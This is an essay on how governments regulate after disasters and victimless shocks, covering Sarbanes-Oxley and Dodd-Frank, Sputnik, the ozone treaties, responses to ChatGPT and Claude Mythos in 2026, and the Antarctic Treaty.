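- *Unavailability.* People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and for the rarest disasters there is none.
- *Mass numbing.* Concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, and may even shrink when the number is huge.
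- *Underdeterrence.* The threat of lawsuits or punishment means little if the harm would exceed anything the culprit could pay, or would destroy the courts as well.

Posner tried to show how costly this neglect could be. He valued a life at only $50,000, far below the $7 million that US regulators used, and counted 12 billion present and future people. That puts the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, so removing a one-in-a-million chance of it would be worth $600 million.

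Wiener raises two good objections. The first is that psychologists, including Slovic, have found that people often overestimate rare risks that they dread. This can be reconciled with unavailability, because people may underreact to a rare danger that has no precedent and overreact once a small instance of it, such as Three Mile Island, gives them a vivid example. The second objection is that the number of imaginable catastrophes grows without limit as the probability falls. No government can prepare for all of them, so some neglect is reasonable.

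Asteroids look like a counterexample. No asteroid has killed many people in recorded history, but in 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide, and has since done so. In 2022 it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed the asteroid's orbit. Critics think the effort is still far too small. *Heaven Can't Wait* (Marks, 2015) quotes NASA's head telling Congress in 2013, a month after a meteor injured about 1,500 people in Russia, that an impact was not something to worry about in the near term.

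Even if the programme is a success, asteroid detection is unusually easy politically. Astronomers can count the objects and calculate their paths, the search is cheap, and no industry makes money from asteroid impacts. Governments also agreed to protect the ozone layer before its depletion had caused mass casualties. In that case an industry did have money at stake, but scientists could measure the damage as it grew. Wiener's argument therefore seems too strong as a general rule. It applies best to dangers that cannot be measured in advance and are profitable to create.

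### Harm caused by software

Software has already caused disasters of several kinds, and the responses fit these explanations fairly well. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software pushed their noses down, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, and Congress tightened the certification of new aircraft 21 months later. Investigators had flight recorders, families could show the public the names and photographs of the dead, and the United States already had an aviation regulator whose mistakes Congress could correct.

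In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The cause was clear, but there was no wreckage or list of the dead, and the most visible response in Washington was a hearing at which an executive apologised. NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in June 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage across many countries. The United States and Britain did not publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018, and the response was sanctions rather than new international rules.

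For AI, this suggests that the most damaging incident may not be the one that leads to regulation. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports on a Dublin panel that compared cyberattacks, harm to children and critical infrastructure failures. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said society had a "very low tolerance for harm to children" and expected more incidents to lead to more regulation. Infrastructure was probably the "least emotive" of the three, though Whitehead thought governments might have to step in if people lost confidence in their banks.

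Proof could still be a problem in the cases that attract the most sympathy. Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute told the panel that getting enough evidence for action on social media took whistleblowers and internal company studies. Conversations with a chatbot are usually private, and even with a transcript, it is hard to prove that the chatbot's words caused a death. In an attack or an infrastructure failure, the developer, the company using the model and an outside attacker could all blame one another.

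AI is unfamiliar, and many people already dread it, so even a minor incident could provoke a large response, as Three Mile Island did, if it showed that developers did not understand or control their own systems. The most likely result would be domestic rules in countries that already have a regulator or a bill. A treaty is much less likely, even after an incident that harms several countries, because the leading powers are competing over AI and no international body has a role in AI comparable to the one the IAEA had in nuclear safety in 1986.

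## Whether laws made in a crisis are worse laws

Laws passed in response to a disaster may be bad ones. The best-known case for this view is Roberta Romano's *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued that frightened legislators act before they understand what went wrong, that they pass whatever proposals campaigners already have ready, and that the resulting laws are hard to repeal.

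### The case against Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. A reform bill had been stuck in the Senate for months until the WorldCom scandal broke that summer, with elections due in November. Republicans then dropped their own bill for the Democrats' stricter one because they did not want voters to think they were obstructing reform.

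Several of the ideas in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 were old. In 2000 the head of the SEC had tried to stop audit firms from selling consulting and other services to the companies they audited, but had to settle for a partial ban, which the Act widened. The ban on company loans to executives was newer and less carefully considered. The Senate committee's bill only required companies to disclose such loans, but two senators proposed an outright ban instead, and the Senate accepted it without debate.

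Romano checked four of the Act's requirements against the available research:

| Requirement | Studies | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Only independent directors on the committee that oversees the audit | 16 | 10 found no benefit, 5 found one, 1 was mixed |
| No buying of most other services from the auditor | 25 | 19 found that such services did no harm, at least at the biggest audit firms |
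| No company loans to executives | 1 | Loans slightly increased executives' shareholdings, which was their usual purpose |
| Executives must certify the accounts | 2 | Investors seemed to benefit at only some companies |

Counting studies is a crude method, because a study too small to detect an effect gets the same weight as a large one. One of the 25 studies on auditors covered only 47 companies. Still, much of this research was available while Congress was writing the Act, and legislators hardly discussed it.

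The costliest requirement concerned internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate. Managers had to assess these controls, and an outside auditor had to vouch for the assessment. Congress had copied the idea from a 1991 banking law. In one survey, companies with revenue above $5 billion expected to spend an average of $2.9 million on outside help, and those with revenue below $25 million expected to spend $222,200. Relative to revenue, the small companies expected to spend about 15 times as much, although only ten of them answered the survey.

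Romano's evidence is about rules for companies and has little bearing on the regulator that the same Act created. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms, sets auditing standards and disciplines auditors. The profession had largely done this work itself. Romano left the board out of her critique, so even if she is right about all four requirements, the crisis may have produced a good institution along with some bad rules.

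### Regulating in the dark

Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* extends the argument to the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which followed the 2008 financial crisis. The Act ran to 848 pages, compared with 31 for the law that created the Federal Reserve. It required regulators to write about 400 rules, and they had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary. It did nothing about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies that Romano considers central to the crisis. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she calls this pattern an "Iron Law", under which major US financial laws always follow crises, use ready-made solutions, contain mistakes and are hard to undo.

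A solution devised before a crisis can still suit the problem. Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates mortgages, credit cards and other consumer lending. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed such an agency in 2007, before the worst of the crisis. Reckless mortgage lending helped cause the crisis, so her proposal fitted fairly well.

Romano's other example, the Basel accords on how much capital banks must hold, weakens the case against haste. Expert regulators from several countries negotiated the second accord between 1998 and 2004, with little press attention and no crisis. Yet Romano thinks the accords made the 2008 crisis worse by encouraging banks around the world to hold the same mortgage-related assets. If she is right, giving experts time and calm does not ensure good rules. She blames political bargaining and the difficulty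 of predicting how banks will respond to any rule, both of which would also affect a law made before a crisis.

### Coffee's reply

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that the likely alternative to a rushed law is no law at all. He starts from the economist Mancur Olson's point that small, well-funded groups usually beat large, scattered ones. Banks can organise much more easily than millions of investors. A crisis briefly makes it worthwhile for a politician or campaigner to organise the investors. Once public attention fades, the industry regains its advantage and wears the law down through weak rules, timid enforcement and eventually repeal. Coffee calls this rise and fall the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

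The attempt to restrict auditors fits this account well, since it failed in 2000 and succeeded after Enron. But if Romano has read the research correctly, the industry was right to resist it.

Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, describes how far Dodd-Frank had eroded by then. Regulators had drafted limits on bonuses that reward risk-taking but never adopted them, and had loosened a rule against banks trading for their own profit. Congress had raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically came under the closest supervision, from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee concedes that $50 billion was probably too low but suspects that $250 billion was too high. Silicon Valley Bank, which had just over $200 billion in assets, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve, in its own review, partly blamed the looser approach to banks of that size.

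The CFPB has been vulnerable too. Congress had protected its director from dismissal by the president, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2020, partly because the design had no historical precedent. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered the bureau's staff to stop work, and Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half. Romano worries that crisis laws are too hard to repeal, but the CFPB's history suggests that opponents can disable an agency without repealing the law behind it.

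Coffee found that Europe reformed less than the US after 2008 but had undone less of its reform by 2018. He suggests that reform and its reversal are both slower there because no single election can change control of the European Union's institutions.

### Expiry dates

Romano accepts that Congress will legislate during a crisis, so her remedy applies afterwards. Each crisis law would expire after five or six years unless Congress renewed it. Congress would specify in the law how to judge its results, for example by whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more for credit. A panel of independent experts would then recommend renewal, amendment or repeal. If the congressional committees did not act on the recommendation, it would automatically go to a vote of the full House and Senate.

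Thirty-five US states passed laws in the late 1970s that made agencies justify their existence periodically. Romano reports that the reviews improved some agencies and closed others, though no major ones. Congress also created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in 1974 with an expiry date. The commission still exists, but its legal authorisation lapsed in 2013 and Congress kept funding it anyway, so an expiry date may not force a review.

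Coffee objects that the industry would dominate any such review, and that regulators usually correct the worst mistakes anyway. His example is the internal controls rule, which the audit regulator later relaxed for smaller companies. Romano replies that these two claims contradict each other, because regulators who serve the industry would not be repairing laws in the public interest. She adds that exempting the smallest companies took eight years and an act of Congress. She also argues that unions, pension funds and trial lawyers are well organised too, and that public hearings are harder for one side to control than technical rule-making.

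The contradiction is less serious than Romano thinks. If industry pressure always pushes towards weaker rules, it will first remove real mistakes and then useful protections, which is roughly what Coffee describes. Romano's point about other organised groups is stronger, although those groups care less about the stability of the banking system than about matters such as shareholder rights.

Expiry dates also change who benefits from deadlock. Normally a law's opponents need a majority to repeal it, but when a law is about to expire, its supporters need a majority to keep it. Dodd-Frank passed almost entirely with Democratic votes, and by 2015 Republicans controlled both houses. With a five-year limit, even one that forced a vote on renewal, they could have demanded large concessions or let the law lapse, whatever the expert panel recommended.

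In *Regulating in the Light*, Taub (2015) thinks the greater problem was that reform after 2008 was too slow. Taub proposes public hearings after a crisis, which would keep attention on the subject without putting the law itself at risk.

### Dangerous dogs

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 is a standard example of legislating in a panic. In May 1991 a pit bull terrier badly injured a six-year-old girl in Bradford, after other attacks had already alarmed the press. Most of the Act was in force by August 12. It banned people from breeding or selling pit bulls and three other types of dog. Starting in November, owners needed an exemption to keep one.

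Each part of Romano's charge has some support here. *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025) quotes the Court of Appeal, which in 2008 called the Act "a notoriously ill-conceived statute". Parliament amended it in 1997 to give courts more freedom to spare a dog's life, and again in 2014 to extend the offence of letting a dog get dangerously out of control to private homes. The list of types also left out later dangers, and in 2023 the government added the XL Bully, which had been involved in several recent deaths.

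Parliament has kept the ban on particular types of dog for more than three decades. Faunalytics' *‘Dangerous’ Dogs*, a summary of research by Lydia Bleasdale-Hill and Jill Dickinson, attributes this partly to the strength of the banned dogs and partly to the difficulty of changing public opinion. But Harding (2022), in *Responses to the issue of status dogs*, cites an earlier finding that policing of the Act was "patchy" after a short burst of activity. This matches the decline in Coffee's cycle. No rich industry lobbied against the Act, so fading attention may be enough to weaken a law.

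*Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies* (Lodge and Hood, 2002) compared dog policy across several Western European countries. It concluded that even one bite can force politicians to act, but only under certain political conditions. Such rapid responses also occurred outside Britain. When two dogs killed a six-year-old boy in Hamburg, Germany, in June 2000, the city introduced strict new rules within days.

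The Dangerous Dogs Act is good evidence that a panic can produce a bad law, but it is famous because it was bad, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Congress enacted deposit insurance within months of the 1933 bank closures, and it worked from the start. Congress also responded quickly to the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, with a clause on new drugs that was keeping thalidomide off the American market 24 years later.

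### Compared with laws made in calm

To show that crises make laws worse, researchers would have to compare crisis laws with similar laws made in calmer times. Romano later tried to test her Iron Law statistically. Trebbi (2024), in *Discussion of “Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?”*, agrees that regulation tends to follow crises but finds the rest unproven. The test used only three banking crises in 102 years. Under a broader definition there were 12 financial crises, covering about one year in three, which makes it hard to say which laws were responses to a crisis. Text-based measures of regulation also often failed to distinguish a tightening of the rules from a loosening. Nobody had estimated how much better an alternative rule would have worked.

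Other research suggests that the pattern may not be uniform. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven major US laws from 1913 to 2020. It finds that a close election or a giant bank merger could also set off reform, and that proposals usually changed a great deal before they passed. The claim that legislators simply adopt ready-made proposals therefore looks exaggerated.

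Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener widened the comparison in *Policy Shock* (2017), a book on how industrialised democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from cosmetic changes that disguised inaction to tighter standards and reorganised institutions. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blowout in 2010, for instance, the US government broke up an agency that had both policed drilling and collected money from it. A theory that crises reliably cause overreaction cannot explain the cosmetic responses. The book also treats crises as a source of new evidence, a point Romano's account mostly leaves out.

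Even for Sarbanes-Oxley, the most studied of these laws, nobody has settled whether the benefits exceeded the costs. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, thought the Act had improved how companies were run, but acknowledged that there was no definitive evidence either way on whether it was worth the cost. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers in 2014 and found that compliance costs had fallen and financial reporting seemed to have improved, but they could not establish that the Act had caused the improvement.

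### Acting early or waiting

Romano's argument mostly supports preparing laws early, though it is often taken as a reason to wait. Legislators know less in the weeks after a disaster than they will two years later, but they usually know more than they did before it. Since they will not wait two years, the practical choice is between designing a law calmly beforehand and designing it in a hurry afterward. Officials can draft a bill, estimate its costs and test it on a small scale before a disaster, even if Coffee is right that the bill cannot pass until one happens. Someone in the legislature also has to know about this work, as the neglect of research on auditors shows.

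Limited knowledge is a stronger argument against writing detailed rules early than against creating a regulator early, because a regulator can change its rules as it learns, much as Collingridge advised. Romano also recommends giving regulators room to grant exemptions and experiment.

Expiry dates suit a regulator's detailed rules better than the regulator itself. If a regulator created before a disaster works, there may be no disaster to justify renewing it, and the companies it regulates can say it was never needed. A compulsory public review, with the regulator continuing unless legislators vote to end it, would keep most of the benefit of Romano's proposal without that risk.

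## Shocks without victims, from Sputnik to Claude Mythos

Laws that officials draft in calm periods have often needed a disaster to get them passed. A shock without victims, which alarms governments by revealing a capability or a danger without killing or injuring anyone, might have the same effect. Sputnik, the hole in the ozone layer, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Mythos were all shocks of this kind. Governments acted after all four, with results ranging from a space agency to export controls that lasted 18 days.

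### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. The satellite was a small metal sphere with a radio transmitter and could not hurt anyone. The rocket was more worrying, because a rocket that could put a satellite in orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

Specialists had less reason to be surprised. According to the Eisenhower Library, Eisenhower had already approved an American scientific satellite for an international research programme that began in July 1957, and the Soviet Union had announced one of its own. History of Information's *NASA is Founded* reports that Congress wanted immediate action, while the president preferred to go more slowly. Congress's case for speed grew stronger after a second Sputnik went up in November with a dog aboard and an American rocket lost thrust after two seconds and exploded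 in December.

Two new agencies followed. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), created in February 1958, was to develop space technology for the military. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) was to handle civilian work. According to NASA's chronology, Eisenhower proposed it on April 2 and signed the law creating it on July 29, less than ten months after Sputnik. NASA opened on October 1.

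NASA could open within 64 days because most of it already existed. It absorbed the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a research body founded in 1915, along with its 8,000 employees, three major laboratories and $100 million budget. Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act less than four weeks after the space law, and the agency it created started quickly for the same reason.

The two 1958 laws did very different things, however. The aviation agency could ground an aircraft. ARPA paid for research and NASA built and flew spacecraft, but neither was responsible for restricting anyone else's use of rockets. Congress did not set up a licensing system for commercial launches until 1984, although there was little to license before then. If the problem was that the United States had fallen behind, new agencies and more money were a sensible response, but they did nothing to reduce the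 danger of nuclear missiles, which was what made Sputnik frightening.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

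| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis |
| March 1977 | The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) organises a plan for ozone research |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| January 1982 | Countries begin treaty talks under UNEP |
| March 22, 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention |
| May 16, 1985 | British scientists announce the Antarctic ozone hole |
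| September 16, 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol |
| January 1, 1989 | The protocol takes effect |

The Vienna Convention came eight weeks before the announcement of the ozone hole, though popular accounts often credit the hole with the whole international response. The treaty was weak because it set no limits on CFCs. Countries promised to cooperate on research and created a procedure for adding binding protocols later.

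Governments had tried to agree on limits for CFCs and failed. The United States and its allies had already banned CFCs in spray cans and wanted other countries to do the same. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, and its manufacturers had plenty of spare capacity. Each side's proposal would mostly cost the other side money. They agreed to keep talking and aimed for a protocol in 1987.

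The ozone hole was much worse than anyone had forecast. Measurements at a British station in Antarctica showed that ozone levels each October had fallen by roughly 40% since the mid-1970s. Yet scientists had not established that CFCs were responsible when governments met in Montreal, and research aircraft were flying over Antarctica that month to find out. The delegates worked mainly from forecasts of gradual ozone loss around the world. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had also announced its support for international limits in 1986, partly because it feared that the United States would otherwise regulate alone.

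The ozone hole probably made governments readier to accept real cuts, although it did not start the talks and was not the formal basis for the agreement. The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths had a similar effect when they strengthened a drug bill that was already in Congress. It is hard to say how much the hole mattered, since DuPont's change of position would have helped in any case.

The protocol required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. These cuts turned out to be far too small, but the treaty also required regular scientific reviews and let its members tighten the cuts without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990, with the link to CFCs established, they agreed on a complete phase-out by 2000 and a fund to help poorer countries comply. In 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996.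 Every UN member eventually joined, and countries have now phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances. This is close to what Collingridge recommended, because governments could easily correct the first limits when they proved wrong.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within about two months it had 100 million users. It showed millions of people what language models could do but did not reveal any particular danger. Over the following months, experts warned the public about risks ranging from disinformation to human extinction.

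Britain's first response was partly promotional. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce on the new models, partly to build the country's own capability in them. By the autumn the taskforce was concentrating on safety. On November 1 and 2, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration committed them to very little. Britain also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute the same week.

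Both institutes are advisory bodies that test models companies agree to share. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes mandatory review, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have made models available for testing before release since 2024. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has never had much money. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) gives its budget as $15 million and cites an estimate that it needs $84 million a year to do the work President Trump's AI plan assigns it.

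President Biden went further in an October 2023 executive order, which used a defence production law to make companies report safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than 15 months later, but the institute continued under its new name.

The EU produced binding rules mainly because it already had a bill. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. That draft regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Governments had started discussing such rules before ChatGPT appeared, but the European Parliament wrote a much fuller set in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version that December. ChatGPT therefore changed a bill already under consideration, roughly as thalidomide had changed Kefauver's drug bill, whereas the United States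 had no comparable AI bill.

### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems first. Nobody had used the model in an attack, but evidence of what it could do caused alarm. The danger was much more specific than the one ChatGPT had revealed.

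The White House began considering a system for reviewing new models before release. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued in May that the administration had no authority to require such reviews, but that CAISI and the federal cybersecurity agency could run voluntary ones. A draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump put off signing an order because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China.

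On June 2 he signed a slimmer version, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. One clause states that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the order would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

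Ten days later the government forced a model off the market anyway. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, to the public. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to comply.

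Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) attributes the letter to a report of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It called the withdrawal a misunderstanding, but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it did so under a law with clear and fair procedures.

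Commerce relied on export law, which lets it privately notify a company that a product needs a licence to be sent abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this covers a chatbot, because users see only its answers, not the model itself. It also notes that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to justify a ban on foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Another company sued on June 23.

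The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to let the government test future models before release, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The law firm Steptoe adds that the company promised to report malicious use and that the department's AI laboratory tested Fable's new safety filter.

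### Whether this amounts to licensing

On June 26, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It released the model widely in July. News reports said the government had approved the wide release, but the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision.

Several analysts concluded that the United States was, in practice, licensing AI models. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, reached this view in June, as did the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), whose author had expected this outcome when Trump signed the order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, which made the framework voluntary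 "in name only".

One forced withdrawal and one delayed release are good evidence that the government could control releases that summer, but weaker evidence that it had a licensing system. "Discretionary veto" might be a better description. Someone who applies for a pilot's licence can look up the requirements and appeal against a refusal. AI developers were in a different position because, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complained, Commerce had acted without a formal testing process or any agreed threshold for danger.

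The framework has not made the requirements any clearer to the public. Officials finished it by the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In November the administration refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). It is reasonable to keep a test of hacking abilities secret, since developers could train their models to do well on it, but secrecy about the procedure and timetable is harder to justify.

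NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful about the order. It argues that any compulsory system would need a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that the order provides for one. If so, the test could become the most lasting result of the Mythos alarm, much as the 1977 research programme helped prepare the ozone treaties.

### Speed, powers and permanence

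| Shock | Response | Time from the shock | Powers | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, October 1957 | ARPA and NASA | 4 months and under 10 months | Research, spending, spaceflight | Both still exist, ARPA as DARPA |
| Ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 28 months, or 13 years from the hypothesis | Binding cuts and trade restrictions | In force since 1989, and much stricter |
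| ChatGPT, November 2022 | British and American safety institutes | 11 months | Testing by agreement | Both still exist under new names |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Model rules in the EU's AI Act | 20 months until the Act took effect | Binding | In force since 2024 |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Executive order | About 2 months | Voluntary testing | A president can revoke it |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Export controls | About 2 months | Binding, on uncertain legal grounds | 18 days |

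The Mythos measures came fastest because the president and the Commerce Department could act without Congress, which also makes the measures easy to undo. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile, and the fate of Biden's order shows how quickly a new president can discard a predecessor's policy. The ozone and EU rules took longer, but they are harder to undo because removing them, like adopting them, requires many governments to agree.

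Sputnik is the exception. Congress created NASA less than ten months after the launch, and the agency has lasted for almost seven decades. It is politically much easier to promote an industry than to restrain one. NASA gave contracts to companies and jobs to congressional districts, and no industry stood to lose from it. A law that limits what companies can sell has opponents from the start.

### Rivalry and specific dangers

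One explanation for these differences is that fear of a rival leads governments to spend money and create agencies that promote technology, while evidence of a specific danger can lead them to set limits. Sputnik and the ozone layer fit this explanation well. So does China's reaction to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat leading players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

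The responses to ChatGPT fit this explanation less well. Britain and the United States had no specific danger to guard against and created bodies that could only test and advise, as the explanation would predict. But the EU, which already had a bill under way, adopted binding rules after the same shock. The bill seems to have mattered more there than the kind of alarm.

Mythos combined a specific danger with intense rivalry, so it is the most useful of the four cases for separating their effects. Rivalry clearly weakened the response. It delayed the order. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that when the government began restricting models, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks objected that the country was abandoning its strategy for winning a "global AI race". Three days after signing the order, Trump also issued a memorandum to speed up the use of AI for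 national security.

Yet the government did impose a limit, and rivalry helps to explain its form. The Commerce letter barred foreigners from the models and left Americans legally free to use them. Unlike a drug regulator, Commerce did not require Anthropic to make Fable safe before selling it. When rivalry produces limits, they tend to restrict who may have a technology, which does little to prevent accidents or misuse by a country's own citizens.

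Identifying a specific danger is not enough to produce strong limits either. Molina and Rowland identified the danger of CFCs in 1974, but countries took 13 years to agree on cuts, partly because American and European manufacturers were commercial rivals. Having few CFC producers and substitutes within reach also helped countries agree. Frontier AI models have no equally useful substitute that lacks the ability to find software flaws, because the skills that help defenders repair code also help attackers break it.

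Four cases cannot establish a rule, especially when people remember them because governments acted. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Commentators called it a new Sputnik moment, but Congress created no agency in response.

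## Treaties made before exploitation began in Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed

In 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep military bases out of Antarctica. Later, less than ten years after Sputnik, they agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. In 1982 most governments adopted rules for mining the deep seabed, which nobody had yet mined commercially. None of these agreements followed a disaster. They are probably the best evidence that rival governments can accept limits in advance, although only the seabed treaty made an international body responsible for enforcement.

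### Antarctica

By the 1940s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) notes that other countries recognise none of the claims, while the United States and Russia maintain a "basis of claim", which means they could still claim territory. In 1952 an Argentine party at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of British men coming ashore. In 1955 Britain tried to take Argentina and Chile to the International Court of Justice, but neither would accept the court's jurisdiction. Governments also feared that the Cold War would spread to Antarctica and that a country would test nuclear weapons there.

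During the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958, twelve countries operated about 50 stations in Antarctica on the informal understanding that their work would not affect anyone's territorial claim. It soon became clear that the Soviet scientists would stay after the programme ended, some of them on land that Australia claimed. Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries to negotiate, and all twelve signed a treaty on December 1, 1959.

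The text, in the United Nations Treaty Series' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), is short. Its main terms are:

- Countries may not build military bases, hold manoeuvres or test weapons in Antarctica, although soldiers may support research.
- Nobody may set off a nuclear explosion or dump radioactive waste there.
- Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.
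- The twelve founders, and any later member that does substantial research in Antarctica, may send observers to any station at any time and may inspect from the air.

The freeze on Antarctic claims let every government keep its position. Argentina, for example, did not have to give up its claim, and the United States did not have to recognise it. The dispute is still unresolved, but building a base no longer strengthens a country's claim.

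The Antarctic Treaty created no agency, and its members had no permanent secretariat until 2004. Members with inspection rights, known as consultative parties, meet to discuss common problems, and a new measure takes effect only when all of them approve it. Observers can inspect anything and report to the other governments, but they cannot order anyone to stop an activity. A dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every country involved agrees.

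The Antarctic Treaty has held very well despite its weak powers. Britain and Argentina went to war over the Falkland Islands, north of the treaty area, in 1982, yet both sent delegates to talks on Antarctic minerals that June. Since 1991 any consultative party has been able to demand a conference to review the treaty, and none has. The superpowers gave up little by complying, because neither had much use for a military base in Antarctica as long as the other had none, and inspections let each of them check.

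### From a mining treaty to a mining ban

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty does not mention minerals, probably because discussing them would have reopened the question of who owned the land. Interest in minerals grew after oil prices rose in 1973. In 1977 the consultative parties agreed to hold off on mining while they worked on rules, and in June 1988 they adopted a convention on Antarctic mineral resources in Wellington, New Zealand.

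The convention would have created the regulator that the 1959 treaty lacked. Nobody could have mined until a commission had unanimously opened an area. A committee for that area would then have licensed each project, and could have suspended or cancelled it. But the convention needed 16 ratifications, effectively including those of all seven claimants, so any one claimant could block it.

Two oil spills occurred within a year of the adoption of the Antarctic minerals convention. On January 28, 1989, an Argentine supply ship, the *Bahía Paraíso*, ran aground near an American research station on the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked roughly 600,000 litres of fuel. The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska eight weeks later. On May 22 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign the convention and would seek a ban on mining instead. France soon took the same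 position. Nineteen countries signed the convention, but none ratified it.

The order of events makes the spills look decisive, and they certainly helped the campaign against mining. They made it harder to believe that companies could clean up an accident in ice and darkness. But there are several reasons to think that their influence was limited:

- Environmental groups had wanted a "world park" in Antarctica for years, and Greenpeace had run its own base there since 1987 to press for one.
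- Australia's treasurer, Paul Keating, objected mainly because the country would lose control of minerals, and possible income, in territory it considered its own.
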